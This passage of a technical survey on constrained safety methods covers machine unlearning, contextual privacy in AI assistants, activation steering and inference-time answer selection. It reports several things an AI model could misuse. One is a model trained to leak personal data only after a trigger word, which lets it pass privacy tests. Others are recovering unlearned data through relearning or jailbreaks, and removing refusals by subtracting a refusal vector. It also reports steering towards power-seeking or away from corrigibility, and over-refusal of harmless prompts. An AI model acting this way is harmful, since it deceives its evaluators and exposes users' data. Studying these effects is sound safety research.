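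An average target also lets thoroughly forgotten answers offset remembered ones, just as an average limit on harm can let safe answers offset unsafe ones. Cheng, Li and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, 2026) saw a version of this when they repaired a model's performance on retained data that closely resembled the forget set. The average forget loss held steady, but accuracy on the forget set rose, because some examples became easy again while others became much harder. Their remedy sorts the forget losses from lowest to highest and penalises changes across the whole list, not only in its mean.

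### Which side to constrain

PDU limits the loss on the data the model should retain. The original model always meets this limit, so PDU can satisfy its constraint while forgetting almost nothing. SAUL requires a minimum loss on the data to be forgotten, which a model that no longer works also meets. The developer therefore still has to test whether PDU removed the data and whether SAUL left the model usable.

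When the law requires a developer to delete someone's data, forgetting should be the constraint, because good performance on other tasks can't excuse a failure to delete. The developer can then decide whether the resulting model is good enough to release or needs retraining. A limit on how much other performance can drop suits voluntary removals from a product that people depend on. For example, a hospital removing outdated advice from its model might rather leave some traces than make its current advice less accurate. BLUR suits the removal of dangerous knowledge, where it isn't obvious how much forgetting is enough.

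A developer who needs to control both forgetting and retention can set a limit on each, although there may be no model that satisfies both when the data to forget and the data to keep are very similar. BLADE comes close to this approach, with a limit for the retained data and a threshold at which it stops unlearning each token.

### Whether the data are gone or only hidden

Low scores on the benchmark questions may mean only that the model no longer answers questions in that wording. Choi and colleagues had a GPT model reword the TOFU questions. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, PDU answered 8% of the forgotten questions in their original wording but 37% after rewording. BLUR answered 49% of the reworded questions, almost as many as the original model's 50%, while SAUL answered 1.5%.

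BLADE held up fairly well against rewording, jailbreak prompts and token strings optimised to recover the answers, but it was less resistant to fine-tuning. One pass over the forget set weakened the unlearning in both BLADE and PDU. Reisizadeh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which relearning and jailbreaks recovered information from unlearned models. A model that never saw the data would also learn it from such training, so relearning matters only if the unlearned model learns the data faster. An attacker who already has the whole forget set also has little to gain, so recovery from a small part of it, or from related text, would be more worrying.

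Forgetting too thoroughly can also reveal that data was removed. MUSE's privacy score is 0 when an attacker can't distinguish the unlearned model's behavior on the forget set from the retrained model's. On MUSE-News, the score went from −99.8 before unlearning to 109.5 after BLUR, overshooting 0. If a model assigns a person's records a much lower probability than similar records it has never seen, an attacker may infer that someone asked for those records to be removed.

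A more basic problem with BLADE is that anyone who holds the files can recover the data, because it trains only a LoRA adapter and switching the adapter off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this reversibility as an advantage, but it is a serious drawback for a deletion request. The developer would at least have to merge the adapter into the weights and delete the original model.

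None of these unlearning methods guarantees removal. PDU's theory assumes losses that are convex over all possible models, and Entesari and colleagues accept that its conclusion may not strictly hold for a real network. BLUR's theorem shows that the forget gradient shrinks during training, but not what the model has forgotten. SAUL comes closest, with an optional certificate that at least a chosen share of forget answers, such as 95%, will fail an exact match. But a single wrong token makes an answer fail the match, so a model that reveals the same fact in other words can still be certified. Choi and colleagues say they offer no guarantee against relearning or recovery attacks. Retraining without a record is still the only option here that guarantees the record has no influence on the model.

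## Keeping a model discreet with personal information

An assistant can expose personal information that was never in its training data. Suppose a user with epilepsy asks an assistant with access to their files to book a clinic appointment and then ask their employer for the morning off. The clinic needs to know about the epilepsy, but the employer needs to know only when the user will be away. Contextual privacy means sharing information only where the norms of the situation allow it. The idea comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms of sharing.

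DP-SGD and unlearning can't enforce this, because the assistant reads the diagnosis in the user's files while it works.

An assistant that withholds personal information can fail at tasks that require sharing it, such as booking an appointment. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) simulates a shop whose sales assistant recommends a suitable product only after hearing half of the customer's requirements. One defence, AirGapAgent, strips the shopping agent's input down to what the task seems to need. It eliminated mentions of sensitive details but cut the task success rate from 58.6% to 35.2%. Stricter instructions also reduce task completion. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, the strictest privacy setting cut violations from 10.3% to 2.1% and task completion from 86.1% to 74.1%.

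### Fine-tuning that weakens discretion

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data can make models much less discreet. It used two tests, PrivacyLens and CIMemories. PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios. In one, a bank manager's assistant has read a customer's balance and is writing to the manager's son, and the model answers yes or no to whether it may include the balance. In CIMemories, the model writes a message with access to stored details about the user, and a judge model checks whether the message reveals anything inappropriate.

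The main experiment used 3,000 office requests, each with two answers. The "control" answers kept to the request or asked permission before using other information. The "helpful" answers used other information without asking. For example, when a user asked about their last appointment, the helpful answer also mentioned their back pain and offered articles about it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PrivacyLens:

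| Model | Before fine-tuning | After "helpful" data | After "control" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Goel and colleagues describe the losses from control data as under 1.5%, but three of the models lost 10 to 16 points. The helpful data were less harmless than the paper's title suggests, because the prompt that generated them called for answers that cross contextual boundaries and a note on which privacy norm each answer violated.

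Better evidence comes from fine-tuning two of the models on 3,000 examples from public datasets, some with additions. These are the relative falls in PrivacyLens accuracy:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 28.5% | 24.2% |
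| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

A fall of 24.3% takes GPT-4o mini from 84% to about 64%. School maths problems lowered accuracy by only 1.7%.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. After training on empathetic or customer-support conversations, the models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Their scores on CommonSenseQA, a test of general knowledge, stayed level or rose. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, as earlier sections described, but these models still refused malicious tasks even though they failed to be discreet with personal information, so a developer has to test for both.

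The size of the effect depends on the test. In PrivacyLens, the correct answer is always to withhold, so a fall in score could mean that a model has become more likely to say yes in general or that it has become worse at applying privacy norms. GPT-4o mini scored 1.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was saying yes almost every time. On CIMemories, where models write real messages, fine-tuning on the helpful data lowered accuracy by 15% on average.

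The CIMemories failures are subtler than sending a secret to a stranger. In one example, a nurse wants to ask her team lead for a different project, and the assistant's memory includes the suspension of her licence. The original GPT-4.1 gave her work schedule as the reason, while the fine-tuned version mentioned "the licensing situation". About three-quarters of GPT-4.1's leaks were stored details that the task didn't need, mostly home addresses. In the rest, the model gave a suitable recipient too much medical or legal detail.

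### Evidence from the late layers

Goel and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B, using 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. They used a logit lens to compare the scores for the private and leaky answers at each layer. In the original model, the two scores were about equal in the early layers, and the private answer scored clearly higher near the output. After training on the helpful data, the scores stayed close through most of the network, and then the leaky answer scored higher.

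They also computed the average difference in activations between private and leaky answers, before and after fine-tuning. The two resulting privacy directions diverged from about layer 25 onwards, and in the last layer their cosine similarity was −0.75, so they pointed in largely opposite directions. The corresponding directions for common-sense questions stayed closely aligned in every layer.

The last-layer result adds little, because that layer largely determines the answer and the answer had already flipped. The separation in the layers before it is more informative and resembles the explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which attributes lost refusals to late layers. But Goel and colleagues tested one model and didn't copy activations between its two versions, so they haven't shown that these layers cause the failure.

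The privacy direction did help identify risky training data. Goel and colleagues removed the 10% of empathetic conversations whose activations pointed furthest away from it, which reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Many of the lowest-scoring examples were personal, emotional exchanges. Mixing in control data worked less well. GPT-4o mini still lost 65% of its accuracy when half of the mixture was control data, compared with 98% when it was trained on helpful data alone.

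They also trained models to follow the helpful pattern only after a trigger word. These models behaved normally without the trigger but leaked personal information when it was present, so they would pass a privacy test that didn't include it.

### Rewarding correct judgements about privacy

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to apply the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the US health privacy law (HIPAA) and the EU AI Act, using a dataset of 6,348 cases. The model first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the training cases. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for correctly classifying a case as permitted, prohibited or outside the law's scope, and 0 otherwise.

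| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 79.7% |
| After imitation | 91.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 88.3% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. The HIPAA percentages match a test set of 43 cases, in which reinforcement learning added one more correct answer. That answer accounts for most of the 0.9-point rise in the average. General ability did not decline, as the MMLU score rose from 68.4% to 70.5%.

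The experiment tests whether a model can judge other people's disclosures, not whether the model itself is discreet. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, object that good reasoning about privacy doesn't guarantee compliant behaviour.

Other methods reward the behaviour directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) uses about 700 synthetic tasks, each listing the details the assistant may and may not share. Training reduced inappropriate disclosure without making the models less useful, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber et al., 2026) uses 3,516 annotations from 599 people that label both leaks and omissions. A judge model uses people's comments on earlier answers to score new answers to the same prompt. Labelling omissions matters because a reward that counted only leaks would favour an assistant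 that shares nothing.

### Adding privacy pairs to DPO

*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) tests a simpler approach called privacy-pressure preference mixing (P3M), which adds privacy pairs to ordinary DPO data. In each privacy pair, the preferred answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected answer reveals it. Each run also included 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs, and lasted 100 steps.

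The memorisation score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the remaining tokens of an identifier when given its start. A lower score means the model is less likely to complete the identifier. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are the percentages of unseen pairs that the model ranked correctly.

| Privacy pairs | Gemma 3 270M: memorisation signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Gemma 2 2B: memorisation signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
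|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 57.9 | 46.1 | −7.3 | 61.1 | 44.4 |
| 269 | −9.5 | 58.0 | 44.1 | −11.8 | 61.6 | 43.1 |
| 538 | −9.7 | 58.0 | 43.6 | −12.6 | 60.9 | 43.1 |
| 1,076 | −10.6 | 58.8 | 42.7 | −31.9 | 59.8 | 48.9 |

The models trained without privacy pairs had never seen the identifiers, so they couldn't have memorised them. The lower signal means that DPO taught the other models to avoid particular strings, not that it reduced memorisation. Yang and colleagues tested only identifiers from the privacy data, so the results don't show whether the models would protect new identifiers or share an identifier with a recipient who needs it.

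In the smaller model, privacy and safety diverged, with harmlessness falling as the number of privacy pairs rose. One possible reason is that the share of harmlessness pairs in the data fell from half to 24% by the last row. In the larger model, harmlessness fell slightly and then rose, but the final figure varied by seven points between runs. All the harmlessness scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so neither model was good at this task to begin with.

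An attack for identifying which preference pairs the larger model had trained on also became less accurate overall, falling from 80% to about 60%, where guessing would get 50%. But with 1,076 privacy pairs, its accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs was still 81%, the same as before, so P3M didn't protect the rest of the training data at that setting.

These results give no reason to expect privacy and safety to improve or worsen together. Hu and colleagues improved judgements about both privacy law and the AI Act, Goel and colleagues saw privacy decline while safety remained stable, and P3M had different effects on two models.

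### Using private data without revealing it

*TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder requirement. Its benchmark, unrelated to the memorisation study of the same name, has 500 cases based on documents such as passports, payslips and contracts. In one test, the model has to pass private details to a software tool, for example to verify someone's identity. In a separate test, a user asks the model for one of those details. The privacy score is the percentage of these requests that the model answers without revealing the detail.

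| Model | Tasks completed | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.6% | 30.8% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33.6% | 38.4% |

None of the 22 models did well on both task completion and privacy, and every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks had a privacy score below 27%. Newer models may do better. Some of the higher privacy scores also reflect failures to read scanned documents.

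These scores come from a system prompt with no privacy instruction, so they partly reflect models answering questions they were not told to refuse. Moon and colleagues then tried four privacy instructions and an automatic search for a prompt that served both privacy and task accuracy. Stronger instructions raised privacy scores but lowered accuracy, and no prompt scored high on both.

TRAP also differs from contextual privacy by counting every disclosure as a leak, on the grounds that the model can't verify who is asking. When the prompt described the user as authorised, for example as the HR manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 26 points and GPT-5's by 19. Moon and colleagues treat this as a weakness that an impostor could exploit, but the same behaviour would be correct if the system had verified the user's role.

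They argue that no prompt or training method can remove the risk. If each of N tokens in an attack has at least a probability ε of triggering a leak, the chance of a leak is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000, that is 63%. But the proof needs ε to stay fixed. Language models give every token a positive probability, but that probability can keep shrinking. Even a model that has never seen a passport number could produce it by chance, so the target should be an answer that doesn't depend on the private detail, rather than a leak probability of exactly zero.

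Their own remedy meets that target for specific values. Software replaces each private value with a placeholder before the model reads the document, and the tool substitutes the real value later. When the masking was accurate, privacy scores reached at least 90% with little loss of task accuracy. Automatic masking of scanned documents scored lower on both measures. The method is better suited to passport numbers, which the model only has to pass on, than to a medical history, which it has to summarise. The model also still chooses the recipient, so it could send the right placeholder to the wrong person.

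### What a limit on disclosure would require

Context Reasoner, P3M and the methods of Lan and of Tamber and colleagues set no maximum level of disclosure. PrivAct comes closer, with a reward that pays for helpfulness only when nothing leaks. If L is the share of sensitive items revealed and H is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

b + (1 − b) · Hᵝ if L = 0

−min(Lᵅ + Hᵝ + c, 1) if L > 0

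where α is below 1, β is above 1, and b and c are constants. A small leak can't buy a positive reward, however helpful the answer is.

But an average of these rewards can still favour leaking. PrivAct uses several agents in sequence and scores an early agent's draft by the average reward of the final answers that follow from it. With b = 0.3, a draft that always leads to safe but useless answers scores 0.3. A draft that leads to nine perfect answers and one that is equally helpful but leaks personal information scores (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so training favours the second draft.

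The results also show that an average leak rate isn't enough, because a model that seldom leaks in a single answer can still leak in one of several. In one four-agent system, PrivAct cut the share of answers that leaked from 8.8% to 4.2%. But when Cheng and colleagues generated ten answers per case, at least one leaked in 27% of cases, down from 41% before training.

He and colleagues do write down a limit. They compare two versions of a user who need the same thing but differ in a private fact, s or s′. The aim is to

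maximise task success subject to TV(Pₒ(s), Pₒ(s′)) ≤ ε for every unauthorised recipient o

Here Pₒ(s) is the distribution of everything that recipient o sees when the fact is s. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With ε = 0.1, a recipient who starts out thinking both versions equally likely can identify the right one at most 55% of the time. Differential privacy similarly compares two training sets.

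This limit covers hints as well as explicit statements. In one test, a shopping agent told the shop that its customer had financial difficulties but did not mention the collapse of the customer's pension fund. A judge model checking for private details approved the message, although the message still helped to distinguish the two versions.

The training method, TWAIN, subtracts a penalty from the reward when a second model can tell which version of the user is real. The penalty has a fixed weight of 0.5, and the method doesn't enforce the limit. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in the simulated shop. The last column shows how often a model not used in training identified the real version, where guessing scores 50%.

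| Training | Task success | Sensitive detail mentioned | Right version identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 50.0% | 90% |
| Task reward only | 87.7% | 50.8% | 96% |
| Task reward with a penalty for mentions | 90.2% | 14.8% | 75% |
| TWAIN | 83.8% | 2.0% | 52% |

Training for the task alone made the agent leak more. TWAIN removed nearly all of this leakage but lowered task success by four points. It worked less well when the agent wrote messages, and the observer still identified the right version about 60% of the time. That would violate a limit of ε = 0.1, but a fixed weight doesn't increase when the limit is violated.

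The method would be closer to a true constraint if it replaced the fixed weight with a separate multiplier for each type of recipient. Each multiplier would rise as long as that recipient could infer too much, so discretion towards shops couldn't offset leaks to employers. The developer would have to specify what each recipient may learn, and set a minimum for sharing necessary details if the task reward didn't already ensure it. Some inferences would remain. For example, booking an appointment at an epilepsy clinic reveals the likely diagnosis to the clinic, whatever else the assistant withholds.

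The limit would also have to cover repeated conversations. Over eight sessions with TWAIN, the observer's accuracy rose from 52% to 55%, so an agent that meets a limit in one conversation can exceed it over several.

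## Steering activations or outputs under a constraint

While a model runs, steering changes its activations or its choice of output without changing its weights. The developer still faces a constrained problem, because steering the model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones or answer them badly.

### How a steering vector works

Each layer of a model passes on an activation, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. To build a steering vector for refusal, a developer runs two sets of prompts through the model, some that it refuses and some that it answers. The vector r is the average activation at the last token of the refused prompts minus the same average for the answered ones. At run time, the developer adds it at chosen layers:

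h′ = h + λr

where h is the activation and λ sets the strength.

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt pushes harmless prompts towards refusal as much as harmful ones. The vector also contains any other difference between the two sets of prompts used to compute it, such as topic or wording, so it can disturb unrelated abilities. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of damage. With the vector added, Llama-3.1-8B resisted every jailbreak but answered only 4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72% of those harmless prompts, but its score on school maths fell from 96% to 1%.

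Adding a vector meant to increase refusals can reduce them. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, built a refusal vector from 20 pairs of contrasting examples and added it at a single layer. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. They then measured how sharply the model's first output token responds to small changes in the vector, and removed the vector's component along the 15 most sensitive directions. This component made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but without it the refusal rate rose to between 88% and 98%. These rates are uncertain because each comes from only 50 answers, scored mainly by keywords. The scoring method can matter a lot, since an unsteered Mistral model's refusal rate was 12% when scored by keywords and 52% when scored by a judge model.

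### Steering only the harmful prompts

AlphaSteer makes the push depend on the prompt. It replaces r with Δh, where Δ is a matrix that should satisfy two conditions:

ΔH_b = 0 and ΔH_m ≈ R

The columns of H_b are activations from harmless prompts, the columns of H_m are activations from harmful ones, and every column of R is the refusal vector r. The condition on harmless prompts is the same null-space condition that NSPO applies to weight changes.

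To meet it, Sheng and colleagues write Δ = MP, where P keeps only the directions that harmless activations hardly use. They then choose M to minimise

‖MPH_m − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

where α limits overfitting. This problem has an exact formula for its solution, so the method needs no gradient descent.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. Harmless prompts give (2, 0) or (3, 0), a harmful prompt gives (1, 2), and r is (−1, 1). P keeps only the second number, so Δ has to turn (0, 2) into (−1, 1). Ignoring α, the solution adds r multiplied by half the second number. The harmful prompt receives all of r and the harmless ones none. But a disguised harmful prompt at (1, 0.5) receives only a quarter of r, and an unusual harmless prompt at (3, 0.4) receives a fifth.

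The full method works the same way, because every column of R is identical and so Δh always equals (w · h)r for some vector w. AlphaSteer is therefore a linear detector of harmful prompts whose score, w · h, sets the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. The score is not limited to the range 0 to 1, so an unusual prompt could receive twice the intended steering, or negative steering that makes refusal less likely.

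The table shows results in per cent. The jailbreak column averages seven kinds of attack, and the last column is the win rate on ordinary instructions, where 50% means no change.

| Model and steering | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts answered | School maths | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed vector | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 | 10.4 |
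| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed vector | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 | 48.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed vector | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 | 48.5 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the fixed vector's protection with little loss of performance. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it resisted only 63% of attacks that wrote the request in a cipher. A competing method that adds the refusal vector only when a prompt's activation passes a threshold scored 0% on maths with all three models, apparently because it misclassified maths problems as harmful requests.

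As with NSPO, the null-space condition covers only the recorded prompts. It also holds only approximately, because the method treats a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. Sheng and colleagues did not test larger models or reasoning models.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

AlphaSteer controls which prompts to steer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, instead ask how to steer any given activation with the fewest side effects. Their method, COAST, scales the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1, then finds the new activation x that solves

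minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d · x = a

The developer sets a, the required cosine similarity with the steering direction. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over tokens from ordinary text, so COAST penalizes changes more in directions where activations on ordinary text tend to be large. COAST then restores the activation's original length.

If every direction cost the same, the solution would be a plain rotation of h towards d:

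x = a · d + √(1 − a²) · u

where u is the part of h at right angles to d, scaled to length 1. When the costs differ, there is no such formula. COAST starts from the plain rotation and takes gradient steps that keep both conditions exactly satisfied.

For example, let h = (1, 0, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and a = 0.6. The plain rotation gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Suppose the second and third numbers usually rise and fall together, so the penalty is the squared length of the change plus 6.25 times the squared change in their sum. The plain rotation has a penalty of 2.65, while the best solution, (0.64, −0.48, 0.6), has a penalty of 0.81. It lowers the second number to offset the rise in the third.

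In tests on four models, COAST had little practical benefit over plain rotation. It raised the rate at which steering produced the intended behaviour by 0.2 to 2.1 points on three models and lowered it by 0.7 points on the fourth, and it changed average accuracy on general tests by at most 0.3 points. At the same steering success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20 points higher than that of adding a vector. Since plain rotation does almost as well, most of that advantage probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed. COAST generated 0.9% to 4.0% fewer tokens per second than the unsteered model.

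The choice of Σ may explain why the extra gain is so small. Azizi and colleagues found that the directions in which activations vary most overlap no more than random directions would with those that most affect the output. A matrix based on output sensitivity might protect abilities better, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test one. Their constraint also applies to the activation rather than to behaviour, so a developer still has to measure the refusal rate that a given value of a produces.

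### When steering for another trait weakens refusals

Steering can also damage safety when it is meant to change something else. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) steered three models towards or away from corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The steering vectors made jailbreaks more successful. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors reduced this effect only slightly, presumably because refusal depends on more than one direction.

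Li and Kasneci therefore learn which direction to remove. For a steering vector v and a learned unit vector b, the cleaned vector is

v* = v − (b · v)b

Training adjusts b to minimise the loss of refusals on harmful prompts, subject to two limits. The KL divergence between the model's outputs under v* and under v, measured on prompts that bring out the trait, must stay below a tolerance. The steered model must also refuse harmless prompts no more often than the unsteered model does. Each limit has a multiplier that rises and falls as in Safe RLHF, but training changes only b.

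The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, as the average / the worst combination of trait and attack:

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

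On average, the learned direction restored about 93% of the lost safety on Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The protection extended to the three of seven attack types that the optimisation did not use. The cleaned vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. On harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

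Removing the limits one at a time shows what each contributes. The table lists changes from unsteered Llama when the vector targets corrigibility, with the effect on a 10-point scale and the other columns in percentage points.

| Vector | Jailbreak success | Intended effect | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.7 | −1.8 |
| Cleaned with both limits | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
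| Cleaned without the limit on harmless refusals | +0.2 | +1.5 | +13.2 |
| Cleaned without the limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.3 | +9.8 |
| Cleaned with neither limit | −0.7 | −4.2 | +50.4 |

Without limits, the optimisation found a vector that made the model refuse half of the harmless prompts, while jailbreak success was only 2.3 points lower than with both limits. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part of a steering vector as separable from the useful part, but the table supports this only for a carefully chosen direction.

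Li and Kasneci chose the tolerance for lost effect by experiment, not from an outside requirement. They used the smallest value that let safety return to roughly its original level. They acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a vector that meets both limits, although their trained vectors came close.

### Computing a vector from private examples

A steering vector can reveal information about the examples behind it. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, compute the vector under differential privacy. For each of n examples, they take the difference between the activations for a wanted and an unwanted answer and scale it so that its length is at most 1. They then average the differences and add random noise to each number, with standard deviation

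σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε)

This method adds noise only once per steered layer, whereas DP-SGD adds it at every training step. After that, the developer can answer any number of queries without using more of the privacy budget. With five steered layers, the total ε was 2.0 for 1,000 examples and 6.6 for 290.

The guarantee is weaker than those values of ε suggest. Goel and colleagues set δ to 1/(5n) per layer, or 1/n over all five layers. Publishing one randomly chosen record in full would also satisfy a δ of 1/n. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in that way, but a smaller δ would give a stronger guarantee.

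They also tested privacy directly by adding invented words to the examples and checking whether the steered model favoured them. For Llama-2-7B, they report that the success of this attack implied an ε of 4.0 without noise and 0.6 with noise. However, the error rates they list for the version with noise, 10% false alarms and 19% misses, give an ε of about 2.1 under their own formula, which is roughly the theoretical limit.

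They describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but steering had little effect on written answers even without privacy. GPT-4 rated how strongly Llama-2-7B's written answers showed each of seven behaviours, on a 10-point scale. Ordinary steering moved the ratings by at most 0.4 points, and private steering moved four of the seven by 0.04 or less. Private steering did better on multiple-choice questions, where it generally improved on the unsteered model for three of the four models tested.

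### Choosing outputs with a calibrated multiplier

A developer can also leave the activations alone and choose among the model's answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the Safe RLHF constraint in this way. Their method, LARA, scores each answer by

r − λc

where r is its reward, c is its cost and λ is a multiplier. To find λ, they minimise the same dual function that Huang and colleagues use before training, with 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. The system then generates several answers to each request and returns the one with the highest score.

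The table shows how the multiplier changed as Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit on average cost for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 answers:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

LARA met every limit that had a solution, usually by a small margin, whereas an exact solution with a positive λ would fall right on the limit. This may be partly because the dual function assumes the system samples answers in proportion to a formula, while best-of-20 always takes the top one. The steep rise in λ near −4.50 is a useful warning that the frozen model has almost no safer answers left to choose.

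LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but the multiplier then no longer corresponds to a limit on average cost, because the score of an unfinished answer doesn't determine how the answer will end. In the experiments, these token-level versions balanced helpfulness and safety less well than best-of-N, as measured by learned reward and cost models.

The same judges rated LARA's chosen answers more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless, though Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of the two. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N answers hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini rating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly one quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned judges. But the gains might also be specific to the learned judges, which resemble the models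 that selected the answers. Wachi and colleagues showed that best-of-N selection can also amplify errors in the cost model.

### Steering compared with fine-tuning

| Method | How to undo it | Running cost | Access needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Restore the old weights or remove an unmerged adapter | None after training | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Usually an average limit, under assumptions that training may not meet |
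| AlphaSteer | Switch it off | A small calculation at each steered layer | Activations | Almost no change on recorded harmless prompts |
| COAST | Switch it off | 0.9% to 4.0% lower throughput | Activations | The chosen alignment with the steering direction |
| Cleaned steering vector | Switch it off | Same as any fixed vector | Activations, and gradients to build it | None |
| Private steering vector | Switch it off | Same as any fixed vector | Activations | A formal privacy limit for the examples |
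| LARA with best-of-20 | Return the first answer | 20 answers per request, plus scoring | Generated answers, with reward and cost models | Average cost close to the limit, according to the cost model |

Steering is easy to reverse, which helps a developer whose requirements change often, because a new threshold needs only a new vector or multiplier instead of a training run. This is a weakness when other people run the model, because anyone with the weights can leave out the steering. Refusals learned in fine-tuning are harder to remove, but an attacker can weaken them without any training. Azizi and colleagues did this to safety-trained Qwen and Llama models by subtracting a refusal vector, and a cleaned version of the vector worked better than the original.

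Best-of-N selection is the only steering method in the table that a customer can use when a model's API doesn't expose activations. It takes a lot of computation for a busy service because it generates many answers for each request. Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start but adds none to later requests, and it can teach the model safe answers that it almost never gives on its own.

LARA's calibration is useful even to a developer who plans to fine-tune, because it estimates whether the existing model can meet the limit. Steering may be enough if λ stays moderate, but there is good reason to fine-tune if λ rises steeply or no solution exists.

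## Checking that the constraint holds and the task was learned

A training log can show a steady multiplier and an average harm score below the limit even though the finished model still answers harmful requests. The log covers only the prompts and scoring model used in training. A developer therefore also has to test the finished model on both the constraint and the task.

### What to compare

Before training, the developer should set aside safety prompts and task questions, and not use them to train the model or choose settings. Entesari and Fazlyab, for example, held out 700 harmful prompts and 200 questions for each task.

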